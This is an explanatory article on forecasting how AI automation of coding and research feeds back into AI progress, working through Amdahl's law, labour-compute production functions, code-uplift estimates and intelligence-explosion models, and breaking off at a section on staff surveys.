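An AI can beat experts at day-long coding problems and still barely speed up a research project, because researchers do a lot besides coding. The overall speedup depends on how much time the other work takes and whether there is enough compute to test the extra ideas and code.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the work, measured by the time it took before AI, now goes $s$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as it used to. A one-year project then takes $(1-f) + f/s$ years, so the overall speed-up is

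$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, and $S$ is 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other half would still take half a year, so $S$ cannot exceed 2. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, $S$ is 5.3 and cannot exceed 10 however fast the AI becomes.

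Making the AI another ten times faster would raise $S$ from 5.3 to 9.2, and so would keeping its speed the same but extending it to 99% of the work. The extra speed would bring $S$ close to its ceiling, while the wider automation would raise that ceiling to 100. The list of tasks AI still can't do is therefore more useful to a forecaster than its speed on the tasks it can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines both effects in one model, in which better technology yields more research per unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

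Amdahl's law also implies that people end up spending much of their time on whatever AI does badly. In the 90% example, the tasks that AI can't speed up used to take 10% of researchers' time. They now take 53%, because a year's work is finished in 0.19 years and these tasks still take 0.1 years.

The formula leaves out any new work that automation creates. If checking the AI's output adds a tenth of the original project time, $S$ falls from 5.3 to 3.4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses Claude in its own research, reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

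### Adding compute

Research needs compute for its experiments as well as labour, and economists would describe how the two combine with a production function:

$$R = \left(a L^p + (1-a) C^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $L$ is research labour (from people and AI together), $C$ is the compute available for experiments, and $R$ is the rate of research progress, all relative to a starting level of 1. The weight $a$ sets how much labour matters compared with compute.

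The exponent $p$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At $p = 1$ the inputs add up, so a laboratory could replace its experiments with enough labour. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula becomes $L^a C^{1-a}$, and multiplying labour by ten always multiplies progress by the same factor, however scarce compute is. Below 0 the inputs are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress, which is lower the more negative $p$ is. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-p)$, which is above 1 when labour and compute are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements.

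Take $a = 0.5$, hold $C$ at 1 and raise $L$ from 1 to 10. With $p = -1$,

$$R = (0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5)^{-1} = 1.8$$

and the ceiling is 2. These are the same numbers as in the first Amdahl example because the formula is the same, with labour as the half that speeds up and compute as the half that doesn't. With $p = -0.25$,

$$R = (0.5 \times 0.562 + 0.5)^{-4} = 2.7$$

and the ceiling is 16. The table extends the calculation to much larger amounts of labour.

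| $p$ | $\sigma$ | $R$ at $L = 10$ | $R$ at $L = 100$ | $R$ at $L = 1{,}000$ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

In every row, ten times the labour makes research roughly two to three times faster. The rows differ greatly only once labour has grown a hundredfold or more, so uncertainty about $p$ matters much more for forecasts of full automation than for forecasts of next year.

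AI labour also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets its tenfold increase in labour by using a fifth of its experiment compute to run AI researchers. $C$ falls to 0.8, and with $p = -1$ the speed-up drops from 1.8 to 1.5. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute is diverted this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found no data on what share of research spending goes on running AI for research.

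### Can labour replace compute?

Estimates of $p$ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would cap AI software progress at roughly six times its current speed, no matter how many brilliant AI researchers were added.

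Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these numbers to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the forecast concerns changes of a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And researchers can use less compute, for example by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory lacks such options. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible and thinks $p$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

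The warning about extrapolation is convincing, but it applies just as much to Davidson's own range. That range depends largely on a judgement about how fast research could go with unlimited labour, which is close to what the formula was meant to predict.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from AI companies themselves. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so the way companies changed their mix of the two should reveal how well one replaces the other. With $w$ for pay and $r$ for the price of compute, the relationship is

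$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about $\sigma$%. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling on how much adding labour could speed up research, even if compute stayed fixed.

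They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

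The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a single calculation and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. The price of a calculation was falling steeply, so on the first measure this share grew as compute got cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. On the second measure, the share grew even though compute was getting more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't easily use researchers in its place.

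The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, as they acknowledge. The low estimate can therefore reflect only whether headcount varied with relative prices after accounting for training compute, so it is weak evidence that experiments are indispensable.

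The high estimate is also sensitive to how compute is priced. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on research speed. In practice the ceiling would be far off, at more than 300 times the starting speed if the weights are equal.

The main disagreement is whether discoveries require experiments close in size to the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that this remains unclear. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is probably the best single argument against a strict compute bottleneck. The optimiser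 Muon, for example, was first used on a tiny model and later on one with a trillion weights, so its discovery didn't need a huge experiment. However, labour also grew quickly over that decade and may have made up for the missing experiments, so a milder bottleneck is still possible.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks extra labour has already made AI progress about twice as fast, although the growth of compute hasn't accelerated. If the estimate is right, it rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because with equal weights and $p = -1$ research could never quite double in speed. It doesn't rule out $p = -0.25$, where the ceiling is much higher. Even the case against $p = -1$ depends on the weights, since with $a = 0.7$ the ceiling would be 3.3.

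Experiments would help more than further arguments of this kind. Ho and Whitfill argue this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI agents supplying the labour to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

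However, $p$ would be hard to measure with the survey. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises progress by 33% if $p = -1$ and by 41% if $p = 0$. Few managers could tell these increases apart, even though the two values of $p$ imply very different progress once labour has grown a thousandfold. A useful experiment would have to change the mix of inputs by much more than a factor of two.

### From eight times the code to faster research

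Anthropic has published a concrete figure for the labour side of the formula. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged on average eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might imply for research. The simplest version takes three steps:

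1. Assume that before AI, researchers spent a share $\beta$ of their time coding. Kwa uses 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he asked.
2. Assume that research output combines code $q_n$ and everything else $q_o$ as $Y = q_n^{\beta} q_o^{1-\beta}$.
3. Multiply code by $M = 8$ and leave everything else unchanged. Output rises by a factor of $U = M^{\beta} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$.

Kwa calls $U$ the researcher uplift. A value of 2.83 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything. The uplift is therefore an increase in $L$, and $R$ increases by less.

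The second step fixes how well code can replace other research work. Kwa relaxes it by letting $\sigma$ vary, where $\sigma$ now refers to substitution between code and everything else a researcher produces, and by assuming that researchers divide their time in the best way. If AI makes each hour of coding $g$ times as productive,

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

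The outside world sees $M$ but not $g$, so Kwa solves for the $g$ that would produce eight times the code.

| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up per hour ($g$) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift ($U$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so producing eight times the code requires AI to make coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for the rest of their job. If code substitutes easily, they spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The close agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of $\sigma$ almost cancels when $M$ is close to $e^2$, or 7.4, and it would cancel less fully if code output had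 only tripled.

At $\sigma = 0$, Kwa's formula becomes Amdahl's law, which fits the data badly. If every project needs a fixed mix of tasks and coding was half of the work, research can at most double, and so can the useful code that goes into it. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either researchers now use much more code for each unit of research or much of the code contributes very little. Kwa favours the first explanation, a real change in how people do research, and rejects values of $\sigma$ below 0.5, arguing that they require implausible coding speeds. Most of the objections concern the value of the code.

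One objection is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, while AI was already writing most of the code.

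The code may also be less useful. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog includes a guess that even if AI wrote 90% of an organisation's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of very low value. When Kwa allows for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. That adjustment still assumes people spend their time sensibly, and they may not. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

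These doubts compound. Kwa reports that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code, and that about half of what remained after adjusting for this might be nearly worthless. The next table shows what each assumption implies for research as a whole. Its last column uses a rule that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to $L^{0.55} C^{0.45}$.

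| Assumption about the new code | Useful code output | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times as wordy, and half of the rest worthless | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast. By this estimate, Anthropic could have eight times as much code and still less than double its research speed, as the company said of its overall progress in April.

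$\beta$ is probably the least certain input. The basic estimate of the uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. The dispute over compute hardly matters by comparison at this scale. For an uplift of 2.83, the production function with equal weights gives a research speed-up of 1.5 at $p = -1$ and 1.7 as $p$ approaches 0.

Kwa's estimate may also be too low, because he assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

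### Why counts overstate progress

When a task takes less time, people do more of it, including versions that weren't worth doing before. Suppose a tool for displaying results would take 20 hours to write by hand and would save a researcher three hours, so nobody writes it. Once AI cuts the job to one hour, the researcher builds the tool and saves two hours overall. A company that measured output by counting code would record an extra 20 hours' worth, and a survey based on how long the job would have taken by hand would record 19 hours saved.

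Anthropic reports a larger, real example. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic counts these fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so they didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

Counting experiments has similar problems. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown considerably, so some of the increase would probably have happened without AI. A laboratory can also double its experiments on the same computers by halving the size of each one. The dispute over frontier-sized experiments is about whether doing so would double what the laboratory learns.

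Even successful experiments can add up to less improvement than their number would lead one to expect. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total computation is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI helps to improve. If the parts start out equal and AI reduces the computation in that part a hundredfold, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have natural limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast, however many experiments researchers run.

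A record of how researchers spend their time would be harder to inflate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track this, partly because automation may shift people towards checking that experiments have been designed and run correctly. Such a record would also help test Kwa's model, in which researchers could produce eight times as much code while spending either 17% or 83% of their time coding. A small share would suggest that AI has made coding very fast and that other work now limits the pace of research. A large share would suggest that code is replacing some of that other work, or that researchers are writing more code than their research needs.

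## How faster research feeds back into AI capability

The loop between better AI and faster research speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements early, so a team that works twice as fast also runs out of them twice as fast.

### The feedback equation

Let $A$ be the level of AI software. It doubles when a developer can run twice as many copies of an equally good model on the same computers. Better software also makes models cleverer, and forecasters have to convert that, rather speculatively, into an equivalent number of extra copies. If $R$ is research effort, a standard equation from the economics of innovation gives the growth rate of $A$ as

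$$g = k R^m A^{-b}$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $m$ sets how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and $b$ sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If $b = 1$, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can add staff and compute. Now suppose AI does all of it. Twice as many copies of the model means twice as many researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and

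$$g = k A^{m-b}$$

Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{b-m}$ times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $m/b$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table uses $b = 1$ and a first doubling time of six months.

| $m$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 13 days | 2.9 years |
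| 1.0 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 14 months | 3.2 years | 26 years | 15 years |

The rows are hard to tell apart at first. Two doublings take 11 months with $m = 1.2$ and 13 months with $m = 0.7$, a difference that noise in any real measure of AI software would easily hide. Progress that fades can still be very fast for a while. With $m = 0.7$, software improves about fiftyfold in the first five years.

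### Why progress would not become infinitely fast

With $m = 1.2$, each doubling is shorter than the last, and all of them together take 46 months, after which $A$ would be infinite. The equation gives this impossible result because it assumes that software can improve forever, that $m$ and $b$ stay constant, and that each improvement is used as soon as it is found.

Software must have some maximum efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, puts the effective limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first automates AI research. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, which take 43 of the 46 months in the $m = 1.2$ example. This limit would therefore rule out infinite speed but still allow an enormous acceleration. Progress would probably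 slow before reaching the limit, since $b$ should rise as good ideas run out.

Delays from training and testing would limit this acceleration sooner. A discovery about how to train models doesn't speed up research until someone has used it to train a model. If these delays made every doubling take at least a month, the $m = 1.2$ case would stop accelerating at about the fourteenth doubling and continue at one doubling a month.

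### Estimating the returns to research

Forecasters call $m/b$ the returns to research. If effort and software have both been growing at steady rates, $g_R$ and $g_A$, then $R^m A^{-b}$ must have stayed constant, which requires

$$\frac{m}{b} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Returns of 1.4 therefore mean that software doubles 1.4 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles once.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents methods for measuring the returns to software R&D. Some of the best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency with the number of researchers. This comparison produced the best-known estimate, about 1.4, and preliminary work suggested a somewhat higher value for language models. The 1.4 figure is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than it appears, because the researchers' computers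 also improved over the same period, and counting only people attributes to them progress that came from compute.

Suppose effort combines compute and labour as $R = C^{w} L^{1-w}$, the $p = 0$ case of the production function, where $w$ is compute's weight. The historical growth rate of effort is then $w g_C + (1-w) g_L$. A software intelligence explosion by definition happens without extra compute, so only labour grows, and the relevant returns are $1-w$ times the ordinary ones.

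Ho and Whitfill made this correction with figures based on an AI laboratory. The table compares their inputs with a more optimistic set in which headcount doubles every year but effective labour grows only 1.6 times, because large teams partly duplicate each other's work.

| Inputs | Compute growth per year | Labour growth per year | Software growth per year | Compute's weight | Returns, all inputs | Returns, compute fixed |
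|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 3.7× | 2.3× | 3× | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| More optimistic | 4× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| The same, with less weight on compute | 4× | 1.6× | 3.5× | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Only the last column matters for a software intelligence explosion, and its values range from far below the threshold of 1 to slightly above it. Changing compute's weight from 0.4 to 0.3 is enough to move the value across the threshold, and nobody can measure that weight to within 0.1. Ho and Whitfill add that the measures of software progress are weak because they rely on average growth rates and don't cleanly capture bursts such as the arrival of reasoning models. They also doubt that an equation fitted to human research teams would hold for a workforce thousands of times larger.

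The estimates may be too low because training efficiency measures only the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Better software also lets developers reach higher levels with the compute they have, and a more capable AI researcher may contribute more than several extra copies of a mediocre one. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimates to account for this, but the size of the increase is largely a guess.

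Naam is much more pessimistic, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which loosely corresponds to returns of 0.1 to 0.2. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. If compute stays fixed, the evidence favors returns below 1, but not strongly enough to rule out an explosion.

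### Four models of the loop

Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023 used this loop to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes how it worked. Davidson started from a brain-based estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI. He combined training compute and software efficiency into one measure, effective compute, and assumed that AI would automate more research tasks as effective compute grew. A key input was how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. Automation increased research effort, which raised software efficiency through an equation like the one above, and so raised effective compute. The model also included hardware research. With Davidson's settings, it gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI, but compute and algorithms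 have since improved faster than he assumed.

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model starts later, at the point where AI has fully automated AI research. In the model, compute stays constant and research labour is proportional to the level of software, as in the second equation above. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They measure total progress in years at recent rates and assume that half of recent progress came from compute. Software alone would therefore have to make six years of its usual progress within a year to produce three years of total progress.

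Their result covers only the software feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues that AI could accelerate progress through better chip technology and more chip production even if software progress levelled off. These loops would start more gradually but could increase effective compute further, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

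#### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project thinks that converting every software improvement into extra workers misses the most important skill, research taste, which means choosing good research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, a company will have more code than it has compute to test it with. Faster coding then helps less and less, but picking better experiments still gets more out of the same computers. The December 2025 version of the model has three stages:

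1. AI automates coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons until it reaches an Automated Coder, which a company would value more than its entire staff of human programmers. It adjusts the trend for research automation and for slower growth in compute and staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, until it matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. The project calls this a Superhuman AI Researcher.
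3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Superintelligence arrives during this stage unless progress fades first.

The project tested whether the third stage would accelerate by simulating improvements in taste alone, without extra compute or better coding. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last, much like the $m = 0.7$ case. But the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The full model also includes growing compute, so superintelligence can arrive quickly even when better taste alone would not be enough.

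The project's earlier model, for *AI 2027*, in effect set $b$ to zero. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. With $b$ above zero, growth jumps at first and then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the speed-up from AI that can't yet automate all coding delayed the forecast for a superhuman coder by about two years. With other changes included, the forecast moved to December 2031.

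The model is also very sensitive to how much progress later doublings of the time horizon require compared with earlier ones, which nobody knows how to measure. If later doublings require less, the trend bends upwards, and METR found that changing this assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. New evidence about the existing trend has changed the forecast too. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they now thought the horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

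In August the project reduced its dependence on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added estimates based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. The wait is then

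$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which leads to about May 2028. Starting from 4, the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey, would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. This is a real improvement on guessing which time horizon corresponds to full automation, but current uplift is itself a matter of dispute. The August version also began to simulate the training runs needed to put software improvements to use, which made very fast progress after automation less likely.

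The November revision was far larger. It followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because this implied slower growth. After considering simpler extrapolations too, all the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down.

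Discarding simulations is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is right and only its settings were off, but it works less well if the model left something out. The surviving simulations happened to produce a large AI speed-up early, so they usually predict an even larger one soon. If part of the 1.7 came from something else, such as more compute for experiments, these simulations match the observation for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the model's failure but could not reach strong conclusions, so the February 2027 date deserves much less confidence than the calculation might suggest.

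#### METR's simplified model

Thomas Kwa built a smaller alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If $S$ is software efficiency, $L$ human labour, $C$ compute and $f$ the share of research tasks that AI has automated, software grows at the rate

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{-\beta}$$

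People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so their labour is multiplied by $1/(1-f)$, the ceiling from Amdahl's law. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the contributions of labour and compute, and $\beta$ has the same role as $b$. The automated share depends on effective compute, $CS$:

$$f = \sigma\big(v(\ln(CS) - \ln E)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the automated share rises as effective compute grows. That share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa chose this, and left out separate gains from research taste, to make the model conservative.

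Kwa's forecast is early mostly because it extends recent growth, not because of feedback. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI had automated about 38% of tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% would take roughly a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. Kwa's starting rates are a fivefold yearly improvement in software and 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute, which together increase effective compute 13-fold a year. At that pace, reaching 99% would take about 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model's median is close to this, in 2032, because automation roughly makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find and for a slowdown in compute and hiring after 2029.

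Software feedback alone can't produce an intelligence explosion anywhere in Kwa's parameter ranges. Near full automation, $1/(1-f)$ grows as $S^v$, so labour's contribution grows as $S^{\alpha v}$, and the equivalent of $m/b$ is $\alpha v / \beta$, which is 0.78 at the most favourable values. Most simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, because compute and staff keep growing while AI takes over more tasks. Kwa found that the date depends mostly on $\beta$ and $v$, and hardly at all on how much labour matters relative to compute. Testing the model on earlier years probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

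| Model | Main inputs | How AI feeds back into research | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute needed for human-level AI, growth in compute | Automates a rising share of software and hardware research tasks | Human-level AI in 2040 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Returns to research, distance to software limits, fixed compute | Supplies all research labour from the start | About 60% chance of over three years' progress in under a year |
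| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Time horizons, compute, staff, research taste | Automates coding, then chooses better experiments | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |
| METR, February 2026 | Effective compute, share of tasks automated | Lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks | 99% automation in 2032 |

Models that forecast dates rely heavily on how much effective compute is needed to automate a given share of research. Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends instead on how strong the feedback loop is once people no longer do any of the research, and data from today's laboratories are a much less direct guide to that.

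### Davidson's three stages

Davidson made this distinction on 12 November 2026 in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. He split the loop into three stages and asked how much the new evidence should change his view of each:

1. A higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a company more research labour, adjusted for quality.
2. More research labour gives it more total research effort, even with the same compute.
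3. More research effort raises the score on the index.

In terms of the feedback equation, suppose labour grows as $A^s$ and total effort as labour to the power $u$. The loop accelerates only if

$$s \times u \times \frac{m}{b} > 1$$

A weak stage can therefore stop an explosion even if the others are strong. In the more optimistic row of the table of returns, $u$ is 0.6 and $m/b$ is 1.5. If $s$ is 1, the product is 0.9 and the loop fades slightly. If $s$ were 1.2, because software improvements also made each AI researcher better, the product would be 1.08 and progress would accelerate.

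Davidson changed his mind most about the link from capability to labour. A moderate rise in the index had produced a large rise in labour, so this link was much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second stage only slightly, because the compute bottlenecks he had always found most plausible would appear after labour had grown much further.

He updated his view of the third stage a little, because some recent progress seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve, as when reinforcement learning began to work well. His views on the stages are linked, because anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the recent acceleration needs another explanation for it. If research effort didn't rise much, each unit of effort must have achieved more than expected.

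Davidson moved his dates for full automation much earlier because AI was better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. Neither fact shows what happens after full automation if compute is held fixed. Improvements in capability could even add less research labour at that point, because during partial automation a better model helps partly by taking over tasks from people, and by then it would have taken over all of them.

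He concluded that an explosion had become moderately more likely but "still could go either way". Others reacted more strongly. In the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson's stages address whether it will compound. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

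Better AI research might also fail to improve AI's abilities in other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people with longer timelines accept that AI could automate AI research but expect a lack of data from other fields to delay progress there. METR's findings concern only AI research, so they give these people no reason to change their minds.

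### Improvements that need larger training runs

The feedback equation treats software and compute as separate, but some software improvements help much more in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* measures an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. This factor is constant for scale-independent algorithms and grows with the size of the training run for scale-dependent ones.

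The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced in language processing, grows with the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a gain of about 6-fold in training runs of $10^{15}$ calculations and 28-fold at $10^{17}$, and extrapolated to about 91-fold at the scale of the original Transformer. Someone who compared the two designs only in tiny runs would have greatly underestimated the advantage of Google's new design.

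The paper estimates that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months, given how much training runs actually grew. If runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ calculations, the gain would have been 155-fold, with a doubling about every 13 months. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for nearly all of that smaller gain. Much of the apparent progress came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as compute grew, rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

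This is a serious objection to a software intelligence explosion, and it is separate from the shortage of compute for experiments. Even with unlimited experiments, researchers couldn't get the gains that appear only in larger final training runs. If software would have improved at half its historical rate with fixed compute, the estimated returns to research should also fall by about half. The more optimistic value of 0.90 would fall to roughly 0.46, and even the 1.2 to about 0.6.

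Forethought's article argues that this reasoning can be reversed. Larger runs may open up new sets of algorithms that nobody could have discovered or found useful before. If so, past progress at $10^{18}$ calculations is a poor guide to what automated researchers could find at $10^{27}$, let alone $10^{32}$. They might start with a large stock of unexplored ideas. This is possible, but it mostly makes the forecast more uncertain, because it gives no particular reason to expect the new stock to be richer than the old one.

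A better reply is that the figures measure pre-training loss, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, for which nobody has comparable measurements. According to Forethought's article, reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must occasionally succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance. Some improvements work better at small scale, though. Filtering the training data, for example, seems to help small runs but may harm very large ones.

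Developers will probably also keep adding computing power as AI takes over the research. As long as training runs keep growing, they will keep producing scale-dependent gains, which automated researchers could exploit sooner than people would. But progress would then depend on how fast companies can build data centres, which is much slower than the doublings of a few weeks in the $m = 1.2$ example.

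## Measuring AI's contribution inside AI companies

Models of the feedback loop depend on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. They have surveyed their staff and logged what their AI agents do. In November 2026, METR, which had earlier timed developers working with and without AI, also published an assessment based on one company's internal data.

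### Asking the staff

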